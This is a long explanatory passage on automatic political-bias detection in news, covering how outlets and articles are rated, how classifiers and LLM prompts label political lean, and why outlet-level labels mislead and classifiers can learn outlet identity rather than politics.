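# Automatic detection of political bias in news: its use in content curation and its effects on polarisation and balanced information

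## What automatic political-bias detection is and why it might affect polarisation

Automatic political-bias detection uses software to judge which side of politics a news text favours. Most systems sort articles or whole outlets into left, centre and right. Others judge whether a text is for or against a named person, party or policy. News sites show the labels to readers, platforms can use them to rank and moderate content, and researchers count them to find out whether a news service favours one side. Scholars have studied slanted news since at least the 1950s, as Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues note in *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023), a review of the field. Labelling articles by hand quickly becomes expensive, as Volf and Simko point out in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025), whereas software can label everything a newspaper prints.

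### One article's path through a system

On 30 November 2026 the news aggregator AllSides posted a Newsweek story about Brit Hume, the chief political analyst of Fox News, who had invoked the First Amendment against President Trump's demand to rename artificial intelligence. AllSides' *Fox News' Brit Hume Rips Trump's AI Renaming Demand* (2026) has the words "From the Center" under its headline. These words are an outlet-level label, which means that they give AllSides' rating of Newsweek and appear on every Newsweek story. A reader could easily mistake them for a rating of the story itself.

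An article-level label would come from the text itself, which is hard to classify here because an analyst from a conservative network is attacking a Republican president. A program has to choose a label even though the criticism of Trump might count as help to the Democrats and the free-speech argument from Fox News might count as conservative.

*The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, built at the University of Pennsylvania, that labels individual articles. It covers 21 publishers, including USA Today but not Newsweek. If USA Today had run the Hume story, the system would have processed it as follows. The system captures the homepage five times a day between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Eastern Time. It ranks the headlines by their height on the page, their type size and whether they have pictures. It saves the text of the top 30 articles but labels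 only the top 20 to limit costs. It removes advertisements, then a large language model (a program such as GPT-4o, trained on vast amounts of text to follow written instructions) labels the article's topic, tone and political lean without being given the publisher's name. Human annotators check a random sample of the labels every day.

A site can then print the label beside the headline, where readers see it before they start the article. A news app can use it in re-ranking, which means changing the order of a feed after a first system has scored each item, often for how likely the reader is to click. If a reader's last ten articles all leaned left, one re-ranking rule might lift a right-leaning item from twentieth place to third, while a rule based only on the reader's past preferences would push it further down. An auditor can use the labels to count left, centre and right articles on each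 homepage. Haider and colleagues have released labels for more than 140,000 articles from 2024 that allow this kind of counting. At that stage nobody is looking at individual articles such as the Hume story, and a wrong label is only a small part of a percentage.

### Lean, stance, politicalness and bias

Political lean is the side of politics that a text or outlet favours. For American news, *Media Bias Detector* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the Pennsylvania system, defines it as how far an article aligns, openly or implicitly, with the views, policies or concerns of Republicans versus Democrats. Sorting texts into left, centre and right captures this only crudely. Volf and Simko, who use these three classes, acknowledge that left and right each range from moderate to extreme, that people can hold left-wing views on one dimension and right-wing views on another,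 and that a single text can support both sides on different topics. The centre is the least clear of the three classes. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) uses a "neutral" class both for texts with no politics in them and for texts that take no evident side, but acknowledges that centrism is itself an ideology.

Stance is a narrower concept, meaning whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) says the target can be a person, organisation, policy, movement or product. Stance also differs from sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of the words. *Task 6*, a stance-detection exercise for research teams, includes a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate for 2016. The tweet is positive about Bush and never mentions Hillary Clinton, but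 a reader can infer a stance against her.

Politicalness is whether a text is about politics. A system has to determine this first, because a lean classifier will label any text left, centre or right, even a cake recipe. Volf and Simko had marked every article in a large news collection as political. A politicalness program that did well on all their other datasets classified only 33% of these articles as political. When they looked at the articles it had rejected, they found that most were non-political, though each had a left, centre or right label inherited from its publisher.

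Spinde and colleagues found no agreed definition of media bias. Some researchers use the term for any slanted coverage, others only for misleading or unfair judgements. PennMAP, the Penn project that launched the Media Bias Detector, defines it as the preferential selection of some stories, facts, people or points of view over others, and accepts that some bias is therefore inevitable because no outlet can print everything. In statistics, bias is a systematic distance from a true value, but Wang and colleagues point out that news coverage usually has no agreed true value to measure from. Media bias can therefore be defined as a systematic departure from fair coverage, but this definition means little unless fair coverage is also defined.

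An invented article shows how much these four judgements can differ. A newspaper reports on a proposed carbon tax. The writer argues that the tax would fall hardest on poor households and that the state should tax oil companies' profits instead. Supporters and opponents get four paragraphs each. The writer never mentions that the bill would refund the tax to low-income families.

The article is clearly political, and its stance is against the carbon tax. Its lean is left, because its complaint is about the poor and its remedy is a tax on profits. A program that treated opposition to a climate tax as right-wing would wrongly label it right-leaning. Whether the article shows media bias depends on how fairness is defined, because it gives each side equal space but falls far short of giving readers the facts they need.

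### How researchers score a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. To test one, researchers run it on articles whose categories they already know and show the results in a confusion matrix, which has a row for each true category and a column for each category the classifier assigned. This example matrix is invented and covers 300 articles.

| True lean | Labelled left | Labelled centre | Labelled right |
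|---|---|---|---|
| Left (100) | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Centre (100) | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Right (100) | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The classifier found 50 of the 100 right-leaning articles, so its recall for that category is 50%. It used the label "right" 65 times and was correct 50 times, so its precision is 77%. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

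For right-leaning articles this comes to 0.61. The formula lowers the score of a program that labels everything "right" (perfect recall, poor precision) or that uses the label only in obvious cases.

For centre articles the F1 score is almost the same, at 0.62, but for the opposite reason. The classifier found 80 of the 100 centre articles, but half of the 160 articles it labelled centre were really left or right. This tendency can be called centre collapse. Here the classifier mislabelled more right-leaning articles as centre (45) than left-leaning ones (35). An auditor who trusted the labels would count 75 left and 65 right articles, and might report a leftward tilt in a collection that has none. Real classifiers can be uneven too. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports a classifier that had higher recall for right-leaning documents on both of its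 test datasets.

### Two kinds of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is the distance between the two sides' opinions on issues. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. In *Mass Polarization*, Lelkes (2016) measured ideological polarisation using long-running American surveys that ask people for their views on a range of policies and where they place themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative. He checked whether the answers clustered at the two ends and how much Democrats' answers overlapped with Republicans'. The public as a whole had not split into two camps, but the answers of Democrats and Republicans overlapped less than before.

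Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer. People rate a party or politician from 0 to 100 degrees, where 50 means neither warm nor cold. Researchers commonly subtract one rating from the other, so somebody who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Lelkes found that Americans' ratings of their own party had held steady while their ratings of the other party had fallen substantially.

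The version of the question that Fiorina quotes in *What About Affective Polarization?* (2024) asks about political leaders and other people in the news, so a cold answer may reflect dislike of a politician rather than of the people who vote for them. Subtracting one party's rating from another's is also harder with more than two parties. In a country with eight, researchers have to decide which of the other seven to count, and *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems* describes numerous difficulties in measuring affective polarisation in such systems.

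Disagreement over policy and dislike of political opponents are two kinds of polarisation, and one can change without the other. A reader who starts to see articles from the other side might take a more moderate view of immigration policy but still dislike the people who wrote them.

### Why labels might help, and why they might hurt

The effect of a bias label depends largely on who acts on it. When a site shows the label to its readers, they decide what to do with it. When a platform uses the label to rank items, the platform decides, and readers may never see the label. In moderation, a platform can use an item's politicalness or lean to decide which rules apply to it, for instance whether an advertisement counts as political. Auditors can use the labels to examine institutions, including newspapers, platforms and, as Volf and Simko suggest, policy makers.

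The simplest argument that detection could reduce polarisation is that slant does harm when readers don't notice it. According to Volf and Simko, AllSides and Ground News, another aggregator, hold that bias is not necessarily wrong, but that hidden bias misleads and polarises. PennMAP argues that exposing bias destroys an "illusion of objectivity" and lets people put what they read in context. Labels do seem to help people recognise slant. In *Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), automated labels made participants better at detecting bias, though labels from humans worked better.

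*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) argues for wider exposure because people who get news only from their own side see different facts and priorities, which erodes the shared information that democratic debate needs, and because partisan content deepens hostility towards opponents. Besides helping readers notice slant, bias labels let an editor or a feed find coverage from the missing side and show it to readers. Ground News, for example, flags "blindspots", political stories that outlets on one side cover far more than outlets on the other. However, Spinde and colleagues doubt that readers want to read several articles on the same event and compare them.

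Labels may also expose lopsided curation, which a single reader can hardly see because much of the evidence is in the stories that did not run. Haider and colleagues recall that the New York Times put ten articles about Hillary Clinton's private email server on its front page in the eight days before the 2016 election. Every article could have been accurate, so the editorial choice shows only when the coverage is counted. Editors and platforms that expect their coverage to be counted may select stories differently.

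Bias labels could also worsen polarisation, because readers who want to avoid the other side can use them as a warning sign. Spinde and colleagues describe selective exposure, the tendency to favour information that fits one's views. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), a study of climate politics, looks for this tendency at the level of single articles, since people who share the same outlets may still pick out only the pieces that confirm what they believe. If they do, article-level labels would give them a finer filter than outlet-level labels.

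A label also makes readers think about party. A reader could judge Hume's argument as one about free speech, but on seeing a partisan tag they may first ask which side it helps. People already tend to judge whether a report is true by how well it suits their party. Opposing groups can also each rate the same article as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media phenomenon, so even a "centre" label could look wrong to both.

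Showing people opposing views could also cause a backlash. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025), a paper on politically diverse news recommendation, cites a 2018 paper by Christopher Bail and colleagues titled *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. If such exposure does harden people's views, a feed that uses bias labels to widen their reading would increase polarisation when it works as designed.

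Finally, readers can mistake a detector's errors for measurements. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models labelled a Guardian photo feature about the border between Finland and Russia. Two called it centre and one called it right. A site that used only the third model would show its readers the label "right" without telling them that the other models disagreed. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), a study of French headlines, also warns that language models may have absorbed from the press the same patterns that researchers use them to detect. The people least likely to know about these problems may trust the tools most. Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 experts and surveyed 150 news consumers, and found that the consumers generally trusted AI tools more than the experts did.

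How much ranking can increase or reduce polarisation depends on how far feeds, rather than readers' own choices, determine what people see. Penn MEDIATED's October 2026 newsletter, *New Tools to Audit LLMs and Study the Media*, summarises a review in Nature in which Duncan Watts and co-authors found inconclusive evidence that algorithms alone drive polarisation. They also found that users' preferences shape exposure to problematic content just as much as algorithms do.

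### Three meanings of "balanced"

Anyone who uses bias labels to correct a feed needs some idea of what a balanced feed would contain. For example, a feed might have ten places for articles on whether a vaccine causes a certain illness, when thirty per cent of the public think it does but almost no research supports them. If balance means equal space, each side gets five places. If it means space in proportion to public support, articles claiming a link get three. If it means space in proportion to the evidence, they get one at most, and probably none.

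The traditional rule of political reporting is to give each side equal space. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) quote the political scientist Robert Entman, who defines balance as presenting the legitimate spokespersons of both sides in a significant dispute and giving them "roughly equal attention". They accept that this can be a sound check on bias in a political or social dispute, but object that in a scientific question it makes a small minority look like half of the experts. This is now known as the false-balance objection.

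They tested this on a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming, published from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post). Of the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they were and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of it. Another 35.29% presented both sides but stressed the human contribution, the approach closest to the scientific consensus. In every year from 1990 on, the coverage differed from that consensus by a statistically significant amount.

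Boykoff and Boykoff's case is weaker on coverage of remedies. They found "balanced" treatment in 78.20% of 367 articles and counted that as bias too because, they said, scientists agreed on the need for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that this confuses what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, since choosing between voluntary and compulsory measures involves costs and values that climate science cannot settle, but it does not undermine the finding about human causes. Mooney's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* reports a later study by Max Boykoff, which found that American newspapers had largely given up the practice in their climate coverage by 2005 and 2006.

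A classifier that labels political lean would be poor at catching false balance. One of Boykoff and Boykoff's examples is a 1995 Washington Post article that set the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country at risk from rising seas, against a forecaster who saw no evidence for global warming. The classifier would probably label the article centre. Haider and colleagues class such "bothsidesism" as a framing bias that is hard to identify because it looks like neutrality. Left, centre and right labels are enough to give each side equal space, and with polling data they could be used to give each side space roughly in proportion to its support. Giving space in proportion to evidence requires somebody to judge whether the claims are true, which the labels don't show.

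## Deciding what to measure and where the labels come from

Before a classifier is trained, someone has to decide what it will label, what the labels will describe and which values they can take. These decisions affect the results as much as the software does. The same newspaper can be labelled left-leaning in one dataset and neutral in another, even when both are based on similar opinions of it.

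### Unit, target and scale

Researchers can label bias by outlet, article or sentence. Rating outlets takes little work, because one judgement covers everything a newspaper prints, but it doesn't distinguish the paper's columnists from its reporters. Rating articles does, but takes far more work. Sentence labels show where in an article the slant lies. *Do You Think It's Biased?* presents BABE, a dataset of 3,700 news sentences in which trained experts labelled biased sentences and biased words. However, a single sentence often contains too little information to judge political lean. Haider and colleagues label each sentence's tone and the party it mentions, but not its lean, because sentence-level lean ratings did not appear reliable.

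A detector can measure lean, stance, or the way a writer produces slant. Researchers distinguish lexical bias, which lies in the wording, from informational bias, which lies in the selection of facts. Calling a carbon tax a "raid on drivers" is lexical bias, while the invented carbon-tax article shows informational bias because it never mentioned the refund. An annotator looking for loaded words might find nothing wrong with that article, and each of its sentences could be fair in one that did mention the refund.

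Annotators need information from outside the article to notice a missing fact. In *BiasLab*, Solaiman (2025) gave them a short neutral description of the event and a summary of each party's position. Haider and colleagues instead use software to group matching factual sentences from all the articles on an event, which reveals facts that some publishers printed and others left out. Choice of topic is easier to measure because it only takes counting. Haider and colleagues followed ten publishers in 2024 and found more than four times as many articles on the presidential horse race as on all policy topics combined.

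Many datasets sort lean into three classes, while Haider and colleagues score it on eleven points from −5 (Democratic) to +5 (Republican). Solaiman rated an article's tone towards Republicans and towards Democrats on separate scales. This distinguishes an article that attacks both parties from one that attacks neither, whereas a single left–right scale would put both in the centre.

Researchers often merge categories, and they do so in different ways. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) counts an outlet as neutral even if the rating company Ad Fontes Media says it skews left or right. Volf and Simko used a collection that separated moderate from extreme outlets, but merged the moderate left into "left". A mildly left-leaning newspaper could therefore be labelled neutral in one classifier's training data and left-wing in another's.

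### How three organisations rate outlets

Researchers seldom label political lean themselves. Volf and Simko gathered 12 datasets, and the seven made up of news articles all take their labels from AllSides. *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024) notes that research on bias and misinformation relies heavily on ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check.

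AllSides tries to capture the average judgement of Americans. In its editorial reviews, six to nine people from the left, centre and right look through an outlet's homepage, headlines and recent articles and discuss them. Each reviewer then gives a score from −6 (left) to +6 (right). AllSides averages the scores within each political group and then averages the three results, so having more reviewers from the left does not shift the score left. The panel can replace the calculated score if its members agree on another. The reviewers know which outlet they are judging. AllSides (2026) has added a version in which reviewers work independently.

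AllSides also runs blind surveys, in which members of the public rate articles without seeing the outlet's name. In December 2024, 761 people rated articles from five outlets in this way. Other ratings rest only on an "independent review", the conclusion of one AllSides reviewer, which AllSides calls the lowest level of analysis. AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating, but researchers do not always use it. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), for example, ignored the confidence ratings in its AllSides data.

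Ad Fontes builds its outlet scores from ratings of individual articles. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, at least three analysts (one left, one centre, one right) read each article and score it alone. They then discuss any differences and sometimes adjust their scores before Ad Fontes takes the average. The company has rated over 94,600 articles and shows from more than 4,770 sources, or about twenty items per source. When it combines these ratings into an outlet's score, it uses a secret formula that gives more weight to low-quality and highly biased items. The outlet's score can therefore be more extreme than its typical article, which makes it reasonable for warning readers about the outlet but a poor basis for labelling everything the outlet publishes.

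Media Bias/Fact Check scores the outlet directly. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* requires reviewers to read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and gives the primary editor the final say. The bias score runs from −10 to +10:

Score = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of news reporting + 0.15 × editorial bias

Its worked example is an outlet that favours a regulated market (−2.5) and progressive social values (−7.5), reports the news with a moderate left slant (−5) and runs neutral editorials (0). The total is −4.26, which is labelled "Left-Center". If the same outlet reported the news with perfect balance, it would still score −3.5 and get the same label. Seventy per cent of the score depends on the ideology an outlet promotes, so the label is a weak guide to how fairly its reporters write.

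The three organisations therefore measure somewhat different things, but they probably still agree on roughly which outlets are further left or right. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) compared one annotator's ratings of a few outlets with the scores of two of the organisations. The ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores for seven outlets and 0.93 with Ad Fontes's scores for eight. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.) Two sets of scores that correlate that strongly with a third on the same outlets must correlate with each other at about 0.7 or higher.

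Seven or eight outlets is a very small sample, though, and correlation doesn't show whether the organisations agree on where the centre is. If one organisation placed every outlet two points further left than another did, their scores would correlate perfectly, but they would disagree about which outlets to call centre.

### Can an article inherit its outlet's label?

Ten of Volf and Simko's 12 datasets lack article-level ratings from AllSides, and most of the news collections give each article its outlet's label. Volf and Simko accept the resulting errors because of a figure in *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). Baly and colleagues downloaded 34,737 articles from AllSides, each labelled left, centre or right, and only 1,080 of them (3.11%) had a different label from their outlet's. If that were the true error rate, labelling by outlet would save a lot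 of work and introduce few errors.

The article labels do not seem to be independent of the outlet labels. Baly and colleagues say the article labels come from blind surveys, editorial reviews and other checks, and they cite AllSides' account of its methods. But the current version of that account describes how AllSides rates outlets and writers, not single articles. AllSides also rates some outlets' news and opinion separately. Many of the 1,080 articles whose labels differ from their outlet's may therefore be opinion pieces whose author or section has its own rating. A screenshot in Baly and colleagues' paper shows a likely example, a column by Marc Thiessen, a conservative who writes for the Washington Post. AllSides had marked it "From the Right" and listed it under his name.

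The way AllSides picks articles would also keep the figure low. Its feed is split equally between left-rated, centre-rated and right-rated sources. AllSides (2026) says its editors use outlet ratings to find articles that represent each side and avoid letting a single outlier stand for a whole side, so an untypical article is less likely to enter the collection. The 3.11% is how often AllSides departs from its own outlet ratings on articles it has chosen, which is weak evidence that outlets are uniform.

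A better test is to have people rate articles without knowing where they came from. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, gave two experts the titles and cleaned text of 3,759 randomly chosen articles from about 100 American outlets. The experts scored each on a seven-point scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. The researchers then asked how much of the variation in slant lay between outlets and how much within them.

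Rating mistakes complicate this, because they make articles from the same outlet look more varied than they are. Braghieri and colleagues treated each score as the article's true slant plus an error:

first expert's score = slant + error₁

second expert's score = slant + error₂

If the errors are independent of each other and of the slant, the covariance of the two scores (how far they rise and fall together) equals the variance of the true slant. On this basis, differences between outlets accounted for only 30% of the variation, and the other 70% lay within outlets. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because a research assistant replaced one of the scores in the 6% of cases where the experts disagreed about an article's direction, so the errors in the two sets may not be fully independent.

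Much of the variation within an outlet is between plain news reports and opinion columns. Braghieri and colleagues trained a language model on the experts' scores and applied it to about a million articles. The model placed 43% of opinion pieces at least two points from the centre, compared with 2% of other articles. At both the New York Times and Fox News, at least half of the articles were neutral or leaned against the outlet's average, so giving each article its outlet's "left" or "right" label would mislabel at least half of them.

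Solaiman found a similar mismatch in 300 articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, each rated by two crowdworkers. The workers agreed with the outlet's label for 144 articles, judged 72 to be centrist and put 54 on the opposite side from the outlet. They disagreed with each other on the remaining 30. Some of the mismatches are surely mistakes, since the workers mainly read three excerpts and at least one of them overused "centre". But even if half of the 54 reversals were wrong, 9% of the articles would lean the opposite way from their outlet, about three times the rate Baly and colleagues found for all kinds of mismatch.

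Centre labels can also misdescribe individual articles. Baly and colleagues say their centre class contains articles biased towards a centrist ideology, but AllSides, which supplied the labels, says a Center outlet may run individual articles that show bias on either side. An article can thus inherit "centre" from its outlet even if AllSides' own reviewers would call that article slanted. Freespoke, a search engine that uses AllSides and Ad Fontes labels, admits to the same weakness on its help page, *Political Bias Ratings*. If a liberal publisher employs a conservative editorial writer, Freespoke labels the writer's work as left-leaning.

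Outlet labels can also understate polarisation. Braghieri and colleagues measured the gap in average slant between the articles that Republicans and Democrats clicked on through Facebook, then divided it by the length of the slant scale to get an index. An index of 0 would mean that both groups read equally slanted news on average, and 1 that each read only the most extreme articles on its own side. The index was 0.16 when they used each article's own score and 0.10 when they used its outlet's average. Outlet averages miss the difference when a Democrat and a Republican both read the New York Times but choose different columnists.

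An outlet rating is still a sensible measure for questions about whole outlets, such as which ones a person visits. Labelling articles, or ranking them one by one in a feed, requires a judgement of each article.

### Why the Penn team scores lean but not bias

Haider and colleagues withhold the publisher's name from the language model, which lets them see differences within an outlet that a single rating would hide. In their data, the New York Times leans left on the environment but is relatively neutral on technology. Removing the byline may not be enough, because the outlet's name can also appear in the text. Braghieri and colleagues replaced it there too, changing "CNN" in a phrase such as "told CNN" to "[Outlet name]".

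The Penn team also refuses to give any article or publisher a bias score, because it has no unbiased reference point. Two people with opposite views on gun control could agree that an article favours the Democratic position. One might think the evidence justifies this, while the other thinks a fair article would have given more space to gun owners. They agree on which way the article leans but disagree about whether it is biased, so giving it a bias score would mean choosing between their views.

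The team instead compares publishers with each other, or one publisher with itself over time. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has drawbacks. The Wall Street Journal ranks as the most neutral of their ten publishers, but they attribute this to its heavy coverage of business and warn that the ranking would probably change with a different set of publishers. The system also misses false balance within an article. Where objective figures exist, as with inflation or employment, researchers could compare the coverage with them and make a firmer claim about bias. Most political arguments have no such figures, so the team is right to measure only lean, although this makes the name "Media Bias Detector" slightly misleading.

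Labelling an article's political lean still requires judgement. GPT-4o tends to label articles that support social justice movements as Democratic-leaning, even when they neither endorse nor criticise a party, because Americans associate those causes with the Democrats. The label can therefore change if a different party takes up the cause.

### How raters' own politics affect the labels

Trained readers often disagree about lean. Haider and colleagues asked three doctoral students in communication to rate 50 articles, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation between Braghieri and colleagues' two experts was only 0.56 before the research assistant became involved. The students may have had an easier task, because their 50 articles covered the whole range of lean evenly, whereas the experts rated a random sample with many articles near the centre, where the order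 is harder to judge. Agreement can be much lower among crowdworkers, whose ratings had a correlation of just 0.23 in earlier work that Braghieri and colleagues cite.

Some of this disagreement is political. Haider and colleagues point out that readers often call an article biased because they disagree with it, and so treat their own opinion as the truth. AllSides gives the example of liberals who might rate an outlet as centre, although Americans on average consider it left-wing, because it matches their own views and they see those as the middle. This fits the hostile media phenomenon. In a trial run, Solaiman found that some annotators treated any criticism of Trump as left-leaning. They would presumably have labelled the Newsweek story about Brit Hume "left", although the critic in it works for Fox News.

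The usual remedy is to recruit raters from both sides and average their scores. This produces a stable number but can hide disagreement among the raters. AllSides reports that more than half of the people who vote on a rating often disagree with it. If some voters call an outlet Left and others call it Center or Lean Right, the average may still be Lean Left. The rating then describes the midpoint of American opinion, which few of the voters may share. It could also change when the public's politics change, even if the outlet's coverage stays the same.

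Another approach is to record who the annotators are, as the MBIC dataset does, so that researchers can check whether those on the left and right label the same text differently. Braghieri and colleagues disclose that both of their experts described themselves as weakly liberal. To check whether this skewed the scores, they compared their model with Ad Fontes' politically balanced panels on 512 articles and found a correlation of 0.83. The correlation alone would not rule out a constant shift to one side, but the articles that their model scored as exactly centre had an average Ad Fontes rating of −0.04, which is also almost exactly centre.

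### Left and right outside the United States

American ratings of political bias work poorly for news outlets in other countries. AllSides rates the BBC, the Guardian and Al Jazeera, but *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* points out that these ratings reflect how people in the United States see those outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check says its system is still tailored mainly to American politics. Many foreign outlets have no rating. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), a study of search results in Brazil, Britain and the United States, had to drop Brazil from its analysis of political bias because Media Bias/Fact Check had no information on most of the Brazilian sources.

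The problem can also arise within the United States. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said that rating local news for bias makes little sense because local outlets serve communities with different politics (Poynter, 2021).

A single left–right scale leaves out some of the political divisions found in Germany. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, used a German survey called Medienkompass, which sorts the people who rate news outlets into seven camps. Four combine left or right with liberal or conservative, so a person can be on the "conservative left". The other three depend on whether people agree with the mainstream media, keep a critical distance from them or reject them. An American panel of left, centre and right raters has no obvious place for the conservative left, and it would not record hostility to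 the mainstream media as a separate division.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert standard for both countries, but found ratings there for only 20 of the 40 German outlets in the survey. A language model that agrees with those ratings may have learned how Americans would place German newspapers rather than how German politics works.

One alternative is to label texts by party instead of as left or right. Biessmann (2016), in *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, trained a classifier on parties' speeches and manifestos, then used it to predict which party and which policy views a text resembled. This can work with any number of parties, and nobody has to rate the training texts because each text's party is already known. But Biessmann found that the more powerful a party was, the more positive its language tended to be. A classifier trained this way could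 therefore treat positive tone as a sign of the governing party's ideology and assign a newspaper's upbeat economic report to that party.

A benchmark for Bangla news labels articles as government-leaning or government-critical instead of left or right. This makes sense where the main political division is over the people in power, but it means that the correct label depends on when an article was published. A newspaper that keeps backing the same party will change from government-critical to government-leaning when that party wins an election, and a classifier trained on articles from before the election could still label the newspaper's articles as government-critical.

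## Building the classifier and testing it

Once articles have been labelled, developers build a program to label new ones. They filter out text that isn't political, then either train a model on the labelled articles or write instructions for a large language model. They test the program on new articles by comparing its labels with people's judgements. This comparison is the hardest part to get right, because a program can do well on a test after learning something other than politics.

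### From article to label

Volf and Simko tested three ready-made filters for separating political from non-political texts on a mixture of news, social media posts, reviews, recipes and other texts, about half of it political. The best, Political DEBATE, was right 90.4% of the time, against 76.3% and 69.5% for the others. It was more likely to reject a political text than to accept a non-political one. A developer would normally correct this by changing the confidence threshold for rejecting a text, but Political DEBATE's confidence is above 0.99 in 90% of cases, which leaves little room to adjust that threshold. The filter also checks only whether a text's main topic is politics, so an encyclopedia entry on the US Senate would pass, and the lean classifier would then have to assign it a political lean.

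Developers who train their own classifier usually start with a model that already captures general patterns of English, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT turns an article into a list of numbers, and a small final layer turns that list into scores for left, centre and right. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means that a program repeatedly adjusts it so that the correct label scores higher.

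Models of this kind accept only short passages. BERT's limit is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Volf and Simko cut every text at 256 because this halved the training time without measurably changing the results. They explain this by saying that most texts show a political leaning from the beginning. The classifier could still mislabel a column whose argument comes in the last paragraph. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* avoids cutting articles by running BERT on overlapping chunks of each one and using the label that most chunks get.

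A large language model needs only instructions to rate an article's political bias. The Media Bias Detector's methodology page prints the instructions the Penn team gave GPT-4o. The model has to judge whether the article supports the Democrats or the Republicans, counting support for a party's viewpoints, politicians or policies. It must write a short paragraph of reasons before giving a whole number from −5 to +5, an order that Haider and colleagues say makes the scores more consistent. The website shows −1, 0 and +1 as neutral. The instructions don't tell the model to ignore an article's topic, so the topic alone can move the score.

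Developers also have to decide how much of the article to use. The Penn system scores headlines and articles separately, and Haider and colleagues found that headlines leaned more Republican on average. In political news, the articles leaned slightly Democratic while the headlines were close to neutral. An app that labelled only headlines to save money would get noticeably different results.

The wording of the instructions can matter even more. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares 14 prompts on five language models, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for left, centre and right. GPT-5.4-mini scored above 0.70 with 13 of the prompts and only 0.491 with the other. That prompt was the best one for Llama 3.3, which scored 0.720 with it and between 0.51 and 0.55 with ten of the others. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs testing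 again on another.

Finally, people check a sample of the labels. The Penn team's research assistants confirm or correct the model's topic labels, but they rate political lean without seeing the model's answer. The blind method is the better check, because someone who sees a plausible label may just accept it.

### Learning the outlet instead of the politics

Almost every article in the AllSides collection that Baly and colleagues assembled has the same label as its outlet, so a model can predict most labels correctly by recognising the outlet. If one newspaper always writes "Mr" before surnames and all its articles are labelled "left", the model can learn to treat "Mr" as a sign of left-wing writing, even though the habit has nothing to do with politics.

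Baly and colleagues tested for this in 2020. They set aside 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets, and used them to test two versions of BERT. Only one version had been trained on other articles from those outlets.

BERT labelled the political bias of 79.83% of articles correctly when it had trained on articles from the same outlets, and 36.75% when it had not. Giving every article the most common label would have scored 41.67%. In a side experiment, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an article 80.12% of the time. Baly and colleagues had already removed the names of authors and outlets from the text, so BERT must have been using other clues.

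The test may effectively contain only 12 cases. The 41.67% is five-twelfths, as one would expect if all the articles from each outlet shared one label. A single unusual outlet could then move the result by about eight points. That can't explain a fall of 43 points, but it makes smaller differences between methods uncertain.

Baly and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a second classifier that tries to name the outlet, and trains the main model to make this difficult:

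total loss = error on lean − 0.7 × error on outlet

Training minimises the total, which falls when the model predicts the lean correctly and when it removes whatever identifies the outlet. Accuracy on the unseen outlets rose to 46.22%.

The other remedy trains the model on sets of three articles about the same topic. It compares an article *a* with an article *p* that has the same lean but comes from a different outlet, and with an article *n* that comes from the same outlet but has a different lean:

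loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

D is the distance between the model's numerical representations of two articles. The loss reaches zero once *a* is closer, by at least the margin ε, to the article that shares its politics than to the one that shares its outlet. Training with this loss raised accuracy to 51.41%.

Their best result, 72.00%, came from adding information about each outlet's audience, taken from the profiles of up to 1,000 of its Twitter followers. The profiles alone, without the article's text, gave 62.69%. Follower profiles are a good way to guess which side an outlet is on. But because nearly every article had the same label as its outlet, the result doesn't show that the classifier could recognise a conservative column in a liberal newspaper, and recognising such exceptions is the main reason to label articles individually.

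Better labels may improve a classifier more than better training methods. Baly and colleagues describe a 2019 contest to detect extremely partisan news that gave teams 754,000 articles labelled according to their outlet and only 1,273 labelled by hand. All the top systems did best when they ignored the articles labelled by outlet.

### How classifiers do on unfamiliar text

A classifier can also go wrong when the text comes from a different period or is a different kind of writing, not just when the outlet is unfamiliar. Volf and Simko tested this on their 12 datasets, which include news articles, politicians' tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4.

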